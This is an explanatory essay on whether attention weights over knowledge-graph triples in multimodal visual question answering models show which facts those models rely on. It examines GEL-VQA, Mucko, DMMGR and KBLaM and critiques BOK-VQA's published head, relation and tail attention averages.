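# Do attention weights over knowledge triples show which external facts a multimodal model uses?

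## Knowledge triples, attention and what it means to use a fact

Knowledge-based visual question answering is the task of answering questions about an image that need facts not visible in it. A typical item is a photograph of a jellyfish with a question about which phylum the animal belongs to (one of the broadest groups in biological classification, just below a kingdom). The picture doesn't show the answer, Cnidaria, so a model needs the fact from somewhere else. One way to supply it is as the knowledge triple (jellyfish, phylum, Cnidaria). The example comes from the dataset that Kim, Song and colleagues presented in *BOK-VQA* (2024), which has 17,836 images, each with one question in Korean and English.

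Many models that receive such facts pass them through an attention layer, which gives each fact, or each part of a fact, a share between 0 and 1, called an attention weight. Researchers often publish these weights as a record of which knowledge the model used. Others dispute whether the weights show this, and judging the dispute takes some understanding of how facts enter a model and what the weights are mathematically.

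Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entity Recognition*, define the task as a function that takes an image, a question and a knowledge base and returns an answer. They test models under several conditions, including a closed-book condition, where a model gets only the image and the question, and one where it also gets the evidence that contains the answer. This comparison is useful because a modern model may not need the supplied fact. It may have learned from its training text that jellyfish are cnidarians, and this parametric knowledge is always a possible alternative to a supplied fact as the source of an answer. The full wording of the jellyfish question names the animal's class, Scyphozoa, so a model that had learned which phylum contains Scyphozoa could answer without the triple or the photograph.

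Recent systems mostly work with retrieved text. *Beyond Visual Similarity* (2026) describes the now common set-up, in which the system searches a large source such as Wikipedia for relevant articles and images, and a vision–language model answers with that material in its input. Triples are more compact, and because each has three parts, researchers can ask which part of a fact the model used as well as which fact.

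### Triples and their vectors

A knowledge graph is a large collection of facts, called triples, that each link two entities by a named relation. A triple has a head (jellyfish), a relation (phylum) and a tail (Cnidaria). Some papers, including *VISPATH* (2026), call the head the subject and the tail the object. *VISPATH* also joins facts into paths. For example, one path links a museum in Chandigarh to its architect, Le Corbusier, and then to his birthplace, La Chaux-de-Fonds.

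Kim and colleagues took their facts from two public graphs. DBpedia consists of facts extracted from Wikipedia, such as (puma, class, Mammalia). ConceptNet's facts are more everyday, such as (sink, AtLocation, kitchen). Together they supplied 282,533 triples about 1,579 objects, with 42 relations.

The answer to a question is often one component of its triple, called the "answer-bearing component" here. In the jellyfish example this is the tail, but it can also be the head. Another question in the same dataset asks what in the image is part of a fishing rod, and the answer is the head of the triple (reel, PartOf, fishing rod).

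A neural network computes with numbers, so the words in a triple have to become vectors first. A knowledge-graph embedding is a learned vector for an entity or a relation, which developers train so that true triples score higher than false ones. Kim and colleagues used a method called ConvKB. Every entity and relation starts with a random vector. The program takes the true triples and makes false ones by swapping the head or the tail for a random replacement, which might turn the jellyfish fact into (jellyfish, phylum, Mammalia). A small convolutional network computes a score from the three vectors of each triple, and training adjusts the vectors and the network together until true and false triples score differently. (In the formula that Kim and colleagues print, the sign runs the other way and true triples get the lower scores. Only the separation matters.)

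After training, each entity and relation has a vector of 256 numbers. The vector for Cnidaria contains whatever helped to tell true triples from false ones, not a definition of the phylum. Because the vectors don't depend on spelling, Kim and colleagues could use vectors trained on English triples for Korean questions.

### How an attention layer computes its weights

An attention layer takes a set of items and returns a weighted average of them. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the version that the BOK-VQA model applies to its triples. Each item has two vectors, a key and a value. A third vector, the query, comes from whichever part of the model is collecting information. The query and the keys set the weights, and the values are what the layer averages:

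$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For a single query, attention first computes the dot product of the query with each key by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. The dot product is large when the vectors point the same way. Each dot product is then divided by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in each key vector. Vaswani and colleagues added this step because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, which makes the softmax hard to train. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the resulting attention weights are positive and sum to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

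In this example, the items are the three components of the jellyfish triple, with invented vectors, and the query is (1, 1, 1, 1). Each key has four numbers, so the divisor is √4 = 2.

| Item | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jellyfish | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 0) |
| phylum | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
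| Cnidaria | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and each weight is an item's share of that sum. The output is 0.24 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.67 × (1, 1), or about (0.91, 0.76). The rest of the model receives this blend but not the weights.

The weights sum to 1, so they are relative. One item's weight can rise only if another's falls, three items with equal scores get a third each, and the weights still sum to 1 even if none of the items helps answer the question.

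The BOK-VQA model spreads its weights over the three components of a single triple. *The VQA-Machine* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2016) spreads them over whole triples, about 76 per image, which image-recognition programs extracted from the picture itself. *Mucko* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) weighs the entities in a graph of candidate facts. Both of these older models compute the score with a small neural network instead of a dot product, but also finish with a softmax. Models also tend to run several attention calculations in parallel, called heads (unrelated to the head of a triple), each with its own weights. Reporting one number per fact requires combining these weights. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, a review of explanation methods for multimodal models, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) call this a major issue and report that some papers omit the method.

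### Three meanings of "used"

This section examines the claim that a large weight on a fact means the model used that fact. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might also make models more interpretable. Authors in visual question answering went further. Zhu and colleagues state that, through plots of attention weights and gate values (a second set of learned multipliers), their model "automatically tells" which entity and which kind of information contributed more to the answer. Li and Moens (2022), in *Dynamic Key-value Memory Enhanced Multi-step Graph Reasoning*, present weights from sample questions as evidence that their model correctly selects the most relevant triples. Kim and colleagues averaged the weights on head, relation and tail over their dataset and read the result as what the model "focused on". Attention weights are just as commonly read this way in text-only models.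 In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), Tutek and Šnajder spell out the underlying assumption that the weight on a word faithfully measures how important that word was to the decision.

The trouble starts with the word "used", which can mean at least three things.

Saying that a model uses a fact can mean that the fact received attention weight. In that sense, the claim is true by definition and adds no information beyond the weight itself.

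Using a fact can mean that the model's answer would change without it. This is a claim about what the model would do given the same image and question but no triple, whereas the attention weight comes from a run that included the triple.

Using a fact can also mean that the answer follows the fact's content. If we replace Cnidaria with Mollusca, the phylum of snails and squid, a model that uses the triple in this sense will answer Mollusca. The photograph gives no reason for this false answer, so it must have come from the altered triple.

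"Reliance" covers the last two senses and means how much the answer would change if someone removed or altered the fact. The two can differ, as four invented models show. Suppose all four answer the jellyfish question correctly and put a weight of 0.67 on the tail.

| How the model gets its answer | Triple intact | Triple removed | Tail changed to Mollusca |
|---|---|---|---|
| From training alone | Cnidaria | Cnidaria | Cnidaria |
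| Recognises the animal from the head, then answers from training | Cnidaria | Some other answer | Cnidaria |
| Copies the tail if there is one, otherwise answers from training | Cnidaria | Cnidaria | Mollusca |
| Copies the tail and has no other source | Cnidaria | Some other answer | Mollusca |

The attention weights would look the same for all four models. Removing the triple shows only some of the differences between them. The model that copies the tail when it can, and otherwise relies on its training, gives the same answer with and without the triple, so someone who only tried removal would conclude that it ignores the facts it gets. The model that needs the triple just to recognise the animal fails when the triple is removed, even though it never reads the phylum from the triple.

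The same ambiguity arises in text-only systems that cite documents. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model relied on the document. They use the term post-rationalization for a citation that merely matches information the model already had. The jellyfish triple would be a correct citation for all four invented models.

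### Faithful and plausible explanations

The distinction that Wallat and colleagues apply to citations also applies to explanations in general. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about text models, is its standard source. A faithful explanation accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output, and a plausible explanation is one that people find convincing. An explanation can be either without being the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often confuse the two or never specify which one they mean.

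They invent a system to show that an explanation can be useful and still be false as an account of the model. The system highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the system than without it, because highlighted punctuation reliably signals a wrong answer. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

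Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules apply directly to charts of attention over triples. The first is that a test of whether an explanation is faithful should not rely on human judgement of its quality, since people who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. The second is that the test should not use the correct answers, because it should work equally well when the model is wrong. A tall bar over Cnidaria satisfies a reader mainly because the reader knows that Cnidaria is the answer, which makes the chart plausible but not necessarily faithful. The human study in *The VQA-Machine* also measures plausibility. Wang and colleagues showed people an image, a question and the model's correct answer, asked them to pick the most relevant fact from a list, and checked how often the model had ranked that fact highly. Plausibility and faithfulness are easy to confuse, even in careful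 work. Tutek and Šnajder define a faithful set of weights as one that falls mostly on the words a human reader would consider relevant, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard that defines plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat an attention map as a set of testable claims about which parts of the input mattered more than others. One test is to erase the parts with the most weight. They point out, without endorsing it, that such maps need the assumption that the parts contribute independently of one another. This is a strong assumption for the components of a triple, because "phylum" means little without "jellyfish" and the three components state a fact only together. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. The useful question is whether the weights are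 faithful enough for a given purpose.

### What people do with the weights

One purpose is deciding whether to trust an answer. Wang and colleagues turn the three facts with the most weight into sentences and present them to the user as the model's reasons. They argue that without reasons, nobody can tell whether an answer came from the image or was merely frequent in the training data, so the system can't be trusted in medicine or defence. The argument is sound, but the answer must depend on the reasons shown. If the model would have given the same frequent answer without those three facts, showing them doesn't protect the user from mistaking it for an answer that came from the image. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible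 but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

Developers also look at the weights to find errors. *Seeing is Knowing! Fact-based Visual Question Answering using Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2020) recommends attention maps for understanding wrong answers. Suppose a model answers the jellyfish question with "Mollusca" and most of the weight is on a wrong triple. The obvious repair is to correct the graph or the search that found the triple, but this won't change the answer if the model took it from training. Checking sources raises the same difficulty. Someone who corrects an entry in a knowledge graph expects the model's answers to change accordingly, but they will only do so if the model uses facts in the content-following sense.

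In some newer systems, attention weights also determine what evidence the model has. *Look Twice* (Morini, Sarto and colleagues, 2026) runs a multimodal model once to find which retrieved sentences and image regions it attends to, then runs it again with those highlighted and the sentences it classified as irrelevant removed. Kibria and colleagues reviewed studies from 2020 to early 2024 and found that attention was the most common basis for explaining multimodal models, and that researchers mostly did not evaluate the explanations systematically.

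## First step: find out what the weights are computed from

"Attention over triples" can refer to several different calculations. An attention layer computes each weight by comparing a query with a key, so the weight's meaning depends on where the query and key come from, what the values contain, and which items the weights are normalized over. For example, if the question never enters the query, a large weight can't mean that the model chose that fact for its relevance to the question. Papers often give these details in their equations and appendices, not next to the attention plots.

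### How GEL-VQA gets its triple

GEL-VQA, the model that Kim and colleagues built for the BOK-VQA dataset, begins with two existing networks. ResNet50, an image-recognition network, turns the photograph into a vector of 768 numbers, and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, does the same for the question. GEL-VQA multiplies the two vectors entry by entry to get a fused vector that depends on both the image and the question. In the simplest version, which has no outside knowledge, a small neural network turns the fused vector into a score for each answer on a fixed list, and the model gives the answer with the highest score.

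GEL-VQA predicts its triple instead of searching for it, using separate classifiers for the head, relation and tail. The body of the paper describes all three as working from the image and the question, but an appendix specifies that the head classifier gets the fused vector, while the relation and tail classifiers get only the question vector. Kim and colleagues reason that the question has more of the critical information about the relation and tail than the image does.

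This is true for some questions, such as "What in the image is part of a fishing rod?", which contains the tail. But the dataset also has the question "Which phylum does the animal in the image belong to?", with a photograph of an ant. For the same question about a photograph of a rattlesnake, GEL-VQA would have to predict the same tail, because the tail classifier would get the same input. The correct tails are arthropods for the ant and Chordata for the rattlesnake. The tail is also the answer to this question, so the "external knowledge" that the model looks up is its own guess at the answer, made without the picture.

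The basic version of GEL-VQA, trained on both languages, still predicts the tail correctly for 71% of questions, compared with 64% for the head and 83% for the relation. A classifier that never receives the picture can reach 71% on tails only if the wording of many questions indicates the tail, or if a few tails are very common. All three components are right for only 47% of questions. The published equations also don't require the three predictions to form a fact from the graph, so the model could predict (jellyfish, phylum, Mammalia).

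GEL-VQA then looks up the ConvKB vectors of the three predicted components. Each has 256 numbers, so together they form a vector of 768, the same length as the fused vector. The model multiplies this vector by the fused vector entry by entry, and the small neural network scores the answers from the product. One version has an attention layer over the three component vectors. During training, this version receives the correct triple for each question (teacher forcing), but in testing it uses the predicted one. It never has more than one triple at a time, which Kim and colleagues list as a limitation because some questions need several facts.

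### Where GEL-VQA's query comes from

Kim and colleagues state that they apply self-attention to the triple's embedding. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same set of items. Here that means the head, the relation and the tail each supply a query, a key and a value. If *E* is a table with the three component vectors as its rows, the weights for one attention head are

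$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(EW_Q)(EW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which turn component vectors into queries and keys, are fixed after training. Only *E* can differ in the formula between test questions, and *E* depends only on the triple. The image and the question can therefore change the weights only by leading the classifiers to a different triple.

Suppose one person asks which phylum the jellyfish in a photograph belongs to, and another asks which animal in the same photograph belongs to the phylum Cnidaria. The first answer is the tail of the triple (jellyfish, phylum, Cnidaria), and the second is its head. If GEL-VQA predicts this triple for both questions, the attention weights will be identical.

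The calculation can use the invented keys from the earlier example: (1, 1, 0, 0) for jellyfish, (1, −1, 0, 0) for phylum and (1, 1, 1, 1) for Cnidaria. For simplicity, each component's query equals its key.

| Query from | Weight on jellyfish | Weight on phylum | Weight on Cnidaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| jellyfish | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| phylum | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Cnidaria | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
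| Average | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

The tail gets the largest average weight, even though the calculation didn't use a question. Other vectors would give other results, but the tail can clearly get a high weight without the model using the question to select an answer.

Self-attention over three items produces nine weights per attention head, but Kim and colleagues report only three weights and don't explain how they computed them. The natural guess is that they averaged over the rows and the heads, which is consistent with the published averages summing to 1.

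The weights could still contain indirect information about questions. Training adjusts $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to improve the answers, so if questions about "phylum" triples nearly always ask for the tail, the layer may learn to favour the tail whenever the relation is "phylum". A large weight would then indicate which part of such triples tended to be useful in training, and it would stay large even when a question asked for the head instead. Because the weights don't depend on the question being asked, if average weights differ between groups of questions, as Kim and colleagues report, the difference must come from the triples in those groups.

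This argument relies on the published description. The diagram caption for this version also calls the mechanism self-attention, but the paper has no equation for the layer and no link to code that would confirm it. If the implementation instead takes its query from the fused image and question vector, the weights can respond to the question and the argument fails. Kim and colleagues interpret the weights as if the model looked for whatever the question had left out. Within a fixed triple, that could happen only if the question reached the attention layer.

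Other designs take the query from outside the triple. *Zero-Shot Question Generation from Knowledge Graphs for Unseen Predicates and Entity Types* (2018) describes a text-only system for the reverse task, writing a question from a triple. The system also spreads its weights over the three components, but its query is a vector summarising what it has written so far. The weights can therefore change from word to word while the triple stays the same.

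Even when the query comes from outside the triple, weights that sum to 1 within one triple can't show whether the triple mattered. GEL-VQA's attention layer assigns weight only within the triple, so a wrong triple gets the same total weight as a correct one.

### Mucko and DMMGR

Mucko, the model that Zhu and colleagues built, has many facts to choose from, and the question does enter the calculation. The program scores the facts in a knowledge base by how similar their words are to the words of the question and the names of objects detected in the image. It keeps the best 100, then discards those whose relation is not among the three that a classifier predicts from the question. The remaining facts form a graph with entities as its nodes and relations as its edges. The weight on entity *i* is

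$$\alpha_i=\mathrm{softmax}\left(w_a^{\top}\tanh(W_1v_i+W_2q)\right)$$

where $v_i$ is the entity's vector, $q$ is the question's vector and the other symbols are learned parameters. The tanh function, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, is essential. Without it, the question would add the same amount to every entity's score, and the softmax would cancel it out. Finding the question in a formula is therefore not quite enough to establish that it can affect the weights, though in Mucko it can.

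These weights belong to entities, and an entity can be part of several facts. Cnidaria is the tail of both the jellyfish triple and (sea anemone, phylum, Cnidaria), so a large weight on Cnidaria wouldn't identify either fact. An ordinary attention layer uses its weights to average the entities into one vector, but in Mucko each weight only scales its own entity's vector as the model updates that entity. The neighbours receive an unscaled copy through a separate route, so an entity with almost no weight can still influence the answer.

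A second set of weights controls what each entity receives from its neighbours. The query combines the question with the receiving entity, and the key combines a neighbour with the relation linking it to that entity. These weights sum to 1 over each entity's neighbours, so an entity's only neighbour gets a weight of 1 however irrelevant the fact is.

Mucko's gate values, which Zhu and colleagues also use to interpret the model, don't have to add up to a fixed total. Each one is a separate multiplier between 0 and 1 for one number in the visual, semantic and factual vectors (the semantic ones come from automatic captions). Low gate values can therefore show that the model scaled down the factual source as a whole, which GEL-VQA's weights can't show, but they don't show how the answer would have changed without that source.

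In a successor to Mucko, the query contains more than the question. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Reasoning for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the entity and neighbour weights but adds a "control state" for every candidate answer. The control state starts as a combination of the question, the candidate entity and that entity's neighbours, and it serves as the query when the model reads from the image and its captions. After each reading, the model updates the control state with what it retrieved, so the weights at the second step depend on the first step. Each candidate answer has its own set of weights. A plot for the winning candidate shows only that candidate's weights, and the losing candidates may have had quite different ones.

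DMMGR, the model that Li and Moens built, comes closer to weighing whole facts. It retrieves five facts by word similarity and gives each a key, which is the average of the vectors for its head, relation and tail. The query comes from the question, and the five weights sum to 1. A large weight means only that the fact matched the question better than the other four, and the search may have missed the right fact. The model repeats the process with a new query in a second reasoning step, so each fact has two weights. The published plots include only some of the "highly relevant" triples, so it is hard to see how the total weight was divided.

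DMMGR also weighs the three components within each fact, and here the formula is unusual:

$$s_j=\frac{1-\mathrm{softmax}(\hat q\cdot\hat t_j)}{2}$$

The softmax measures how well component *j* matches the question, and the subtraction reverses the order. Suppose the question asks about a phylum, so the softmax gives 0.2 to jellyfish, 0.7 to phylum and 0.1 to Cnidaria. The weights are then 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45. Dividing by 2 makes them sum to 1 and prevents any component from getting more than half. The reversal presumably exists because the answer tends to be the part of the fact that the question leaves out, but it always gives the largest weight to the component that matches the question least. If Cnidaria gets the largest weight, the model may have learned to find answers, or "Cnidaria" may simply have been the part least like the question.

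### KBLaM

KBLaM (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) is a text-only language model with a knowledge base built into its attention layers. It computes a key from each triple's head and relation, written as a phrase such as "The phylum of jellyfish", and a value from the tail, "Cnidaria". A ready-made sentence encoder turns both pieces of text into vectors, and a learned adapter converts the vectors into a form that the language model can use. The queries come from the prompt's tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

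The key doesn't contain the tail, so the tail can't affect the triple's weight within a layer. If we replaced Cnidaria with Mollusca in the knowledge base, the triple would get exactly the same weight in the first layer, even though the fact would now be false. In later layers the weight might shift a little, because the prompt's tokens would by then contain some information from the altered triple. A large weight in KBLaM therefore means that a token matched a head and a relation. These matches often pick out the right triple, but they can't show whether the tail was useful to the model.

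The layout also favours questions that ask for the tail. For the fishing-rod question in BOK-VQA, the useful fact would be (reel, PartOf, fishing rod). The question mentions the fishing rod, but in KBLaM it would be part of the value and so couldn't help match the question to the fact. The DMMGR paper criticises this kind of key for the same reason, so DMMGR's key averages all three components.

In each layer, a token's weights on all the triples and on the prompt up to and including that token together sum to 1. KBLaM can therefore give the whole knowledge base very little weight, which GEL-VQA can't do with its single triple. A plot shows this only if it includes the prompt's share, and Wang and colleagues leave that share out of the plot they use to show that KBLaM is interpretable. Their plot shows the weights on ten triples in the 15th of the model's 32 layers, averaged over 32 attention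 heads.

Weights from knowledge bases of different sizes aren't directly comparable either. To keep a large knowledge base from outweighing the prompt, KBLaM multiplies the exponential of each triple's score by 100/*M*, where *M* is the number of triples. This factor is 1 for a base of 100 triples and 0.01 for a base of 10,000, so a triple that matches the question equally well gets a much smaller weight in the larger base.

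Another text-only system, *SR-KI* (2025), uses the same keys and values but also supervises the attention during training, directly rewarding weight on the right triple. High weight on that triple is therefore a sign that the training worked, and weaker evidence that the model depends on the fact.

### Triples written into the prompt

Current multimodal models usually get their facts as text. *mKG-RAG* (2025) retrieves them from knowledge graphs that cover both text and images. *MMCOMET* (2026) includes its prompt for visual question answering, which gives the retrieved facts and then the question, with an instruction to answer mainly from the image and to ignore facts that are irrelevant, vague or not supported by the image. With a prompt like this, a low weight on a fact may just mean that the model followed its instructions.

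This design has no separate attention over triples. The fact is a string of tokens among many others, and each token has a weight from every later token in every attention head of every layer. The language model that KBLaM builds on has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 1,024 weights for every pair of tokens. A single number for "the attention on Cnidaria" depends on which of these weights the researcher chose and how they combined them. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) notes that existing methods of scoring heads all combine the weights over the tokens that the model should retrieve, then combine the results over the tokens that do the retrieving. The researcher chooses both sets of tokens.

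The choice of heads matters a great deal. If one head out of 32 puts 0.90 of its weight on a fact and the others put 0.01 each, the average is below 0.04. Heads this specialised exist, at least for images. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) identifies single heads whose attention picks out the relevant image from several about as well as dedicated image-search models do. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) blocked heads from passing on image information and found that the important ones were mostly in the middle and later layers, and that the same few were important across many examples. Neither study looked at knowledge triples, but an average over all heads could just as easily hide a head that reads a triple.

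A fact in a prompt also shares the attention weight with the image. According to *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), an image takes up about 256 tokens in the Gemma3 model and averages of 209 and 270 in two Qwen models. If a prompt has 256 image tokens, 100 tokens of other text and a ten-token triple, the triple would get 2.7% of the weight if the weight were spread evenly over all the tokens. A weight of 5% would be nearly twice that, but on a plot it would look as if the model had mostly ignored the triple.

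Information from a fact's components also mixes, because a token in these models can use information from earlier tokens but not later ones. By the middle layers, the tokens for "Cnidaria" have probably absorbed information from the earlier "jellyfish" and "phylum", so weight on the tail may partly reflect the rest of the fact. In *MMCOMET*'s prompt, the facts come before the question, so their keys and values can't contain information about it. The question influences the weights through the queries of later tokens. If the question came first, the fact's tokens could already carry information about it.

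The table compares the designs. For Mucko and DMMGR, which each have two kinds of weight, it lists them separately.

| Design | Query | Key | Value | Items that share the total of 1 | What a large weight can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEL-VQA, as described | Each component of the triple | Each component | Each component | Head, relation and tail of one predicted triple | Which component the layer favours in this triple, whatever the question |
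| Mucko, entities | Question | Entity | The entity's own vector, scaled but not averaged | All entities in the graph of candidate facts | Which entity matches the question best |
| Mucko, neighbours | Question and receiving entity | Neighbour and relation | Neighbour and relation | Neighbours of one entity | Which neighbour matches best |
| DMMGR, facts | Question | Average of head, relation and tail | The three components, weighted | Five retrieved facts | Which of the five matches the question best |
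| DMMGR, components | Question | Each component | Each component | Head, relation and tail of one fact | Which component matches the question least |
| KBLaM (text-only) | Each prompt token | Head and relation | Tail | All triples, plus the prompt up to that token | Which head and relation match that token |
| Triples in the prompt | Each token | That token and all earlier ones | The same tokens | The whole prompt so far, including the image | What one attention head in one layer matches to one token |

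## Reading the published figures for head, relation and tail

Kim and colleagues sorted the BOK-VQA questions by which parts of the triple appear in the question, then averaged GEL-VQA's attention weights within each group. The question "What category does the iguana in the image belong to?" contains the head of its triple, (iguana, order, Squamata). "What in the image is related to Central America?" contains the tail of (macaw, RelatedTo, Central America). Questions in a third group contain both the head and the tail.

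| The question names | Weight on head | Weight on relation | Weight on tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| the head | 0.3239 | 0.2587 | 0.4174 |
| the tail | 0.3280 | 0.2790 | 0.3930 |
| both | 0.3329 | 0.2819 | 0.3852 |

They conclude that the model attends to whichever parts of the fact the question leaves out. If the question names the head, the model already has that part and attends to the tail. If the question names the tail, the model attends to the head and the relation, and if it names both the head and the tail, the model attends to the relation. They suggest that the tail gets the most weight overall because it often states the outcome of the relation, which is what the model mainly needs from outside knowledge. They concede that "the differences in attention scores were marginal".

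If the attention layer works as described, the wording of a question can affect the weights only by changing the predicted triple. That already counts against this reading, but the published description may be incomplete, and we can also test the reading's predictions directly against the numbers.

### Testing the reading row by row

In all three rows, the tail has the most weight, then the head, then the relation. If the model gave the most weight to whichever component was missing from the question, the order should change with the question. The last row is the hardest to reconcile with that interpretation, because the question includes both the head and the tail, yet the missing relation still gets the least weight.

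In the middle row, the question supplies the tail, and the tail gets the most weight. Kim and colleagues describe the weights on head and tail as relatively even here, although the tail leads the head by 0.065 and the head leads the relation by only 0.049. They also say that the model tended to focus on the head and the relation, but those two together get 0.607, less than the 0.667 they would get if the layer split its weight evenly among the three components.

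The middle row also shows how poorly the weights track the answer. In Kim and colleagues' printed examples of questions that name the tail, the answer is the head: reel, macaw, leopard, lily of the valley, fire hydrant. The head should therefore get a high weight both because the question omits it and because it is the answer, but its average weight is 0.3280, slightly below a third. Taking the component with the most weight as the answer would select the tail, Central America, instead of the head, macaw.

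The first row fits the reading best. The question leaves out the tail, and the tail gets 0.4174, the largest number in the table. But the relation gets less than the head, even though the question already supplies the head. A possible defence is that many questions also name the relation ("Which phylum does..."), so the model may not need it from the triple. Kim and colleagues didn't sort questions by whether they name the relation, so we can't test this with their table. The defence is also hard to reconcile with their account of the last row, where they treat the relation as the part that the question leaves out.

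The differences between rows are a fairer test than the order within each row, because the layer might generally give tails more weight and still adjust its weights to the question.

| Change in what the question names | Head | Relation | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the head to the tail | +0.0041 | +0.0203 | −0.0244 |
| From the head to both | +0.0090 | +0.0232 | −0.0322 |
| From the tail to both | +0.0049 | +0.0029 | −0.0078 |

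Of the published figures, those for the tail best support the reading. As the reading predicts, the tail's weight is 0.0244 lower when the question names the tail instead of the head, and 0.0322 lower when the question names the tail as well as the head.

The head's weight rises by 0.0049, to its highest value in the table, when a question that names the tail also names the head, although it was predicted to fall. When the question names the tail instead of the head, most of the weight that the tail loses goes to the relation. The head gains only 0.0041, although it is usually the answer to these questions.

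Kim and colleagues point out that the relation's weight is higher in the last row than in the other two, but it is only 0.0029 higher than in the middle row, where the relation was not the only missing part. The one sizeable effect in the table is that the tail gets less weight when the question names it. Since the weights in each row sum to 1, the relation's gain is mostly a result of that drop.

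### How close the weights are to an even split

An even split would give each component 0.3333. The head is within 0.01 of this in every row. The tail in the first row is furthest from it, at 0.0841 above.

Entropy expresses the evenness of a whole row in one number. For weights $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ it is

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one component gets all the weight, and reaches its maximum, ln 3 or about 1.099, when all three get the same. The first row has an entropy of about 1.080, or 98% of the maximum, and the other two rows are at about 99%. The invented weights in the earlier jellyfish example (0.24, 0.09 and 0.67) are at only 75%. Entropy changes slowly near an even split, so weights at 98% can still reflect a real preference. In the first row, the tail gets 1.6 times as much weight as the relation. But "focused on" is a strong description of weights this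 close to even.

Average weights can also be much more even than the weights on individual questions. For example, one attention layer could give every question in the first group exactly the published weights, while another always puts 0.90 on one component and 0.05 on each of the other two. If the 0.90 falls on the tail for 43% of the questions, the head for 32% and the relation for 25%, both layers average 0.32 for the head, 0.26 for the relation and 0.42 for the tail, to two decimal places. Yet the second layer's weights are sharply concentrated on every question, with an entropy of only 36% of the maximum.

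The individual cases that Kim and colleagues illustrate aren't enough to distinguish these two layers. They published attention pictures for a butterfly question and, in an appendix, for questions about a leopard, a lily of the valley, a macaw and an iguana. They report that the tail scored highest "in most cases", but don't give a proportion. Five pictures from a dataset of 17,836 questions can't establish how common the pattern is. A histogram of the tail's weight over all the questions would show this and take no more space.

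Averaging over the layer's attention heads could likewise hide a specialised one. In *Mind What Matters for Reasoning*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads in larger multimodal models by how much of their weight on the image fell on the relevant region. Only a small subset focused on that region, while others spread their weight widely or put it on irrelevant regions. When they trained models to attend to the relevant regions, guiding only this subset (3% to 15% of all heads) worked better than guiding every head. This shows why a flat average is weak evidence that specialised heads are absent, though it doesn't show that GEL-VQA has them, because its small layer over three vectors is a very different mechanism.

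### What the averages leave out

Kim and colleagues report no group sizes, no measure of how much the weights vary between questions and no significance test. Whether differences this small could be chance depends heavily on the group sizes. Suppose the tail's weight and the relation's weight each have a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions. With 5,000 questions per group, the standard error of a difference between two groups would be 0.002. The tail's fall of 0.0244 would be 12 times that, far too large to be chance, but the relation's rise of 0.0029 between the last two rows could easily be chance. With only 50 questions per group, the standard error would be 0.02, and even the tail's fall could be chance.

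Even this calculation is generous, because it counts every question as separate evidence. If the weights depend only on the triple, 20 questions that share a triple give the same observation 20 times. The weights also vary between training runs. Kim and colleagues list five random seeds (the starting points for a run's random choices) but don't say whether the attention averages come from one run or several.

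It is also unclear which questions belong to which group. The averages supposedly cover the entire dataset, but "Which phylum does the animal in the image belong to?" contains neither the head nor the tail of (ant, phylum, arthropods), so it fits none of the three groups. The jellyfish question might change groups with the language. The English version mentions Scyphozoa but not jellyfish. The Korean version calls the same class *haeparigang*, a word that contains *haepari* (jellyfish), so a program searching for the head's name would find it in Korean but not in English. Kim and colleagues don't explain how they matched names, or whether the averages come from the Korean, English or bilingual model.

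It is also unclear whether the averages use predicted or correct triples. In testing, GEL-VQA uses its predicted triples, which are often wrong. If the averages use these, many of the weights belong to a wrong head, relation or tail. A question could name the correct tail, Central America, while the weight in the "tail" column went to another entity that the model had predicted. If the averages use the correct triples instead, they describe the layer under conditions that don't occur in testing.

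### Different questions come with different triples

The tail's lower weight in the second and third rows may be unrelated to what the question supplies, because the groups contain different questions, with different relations and entities.

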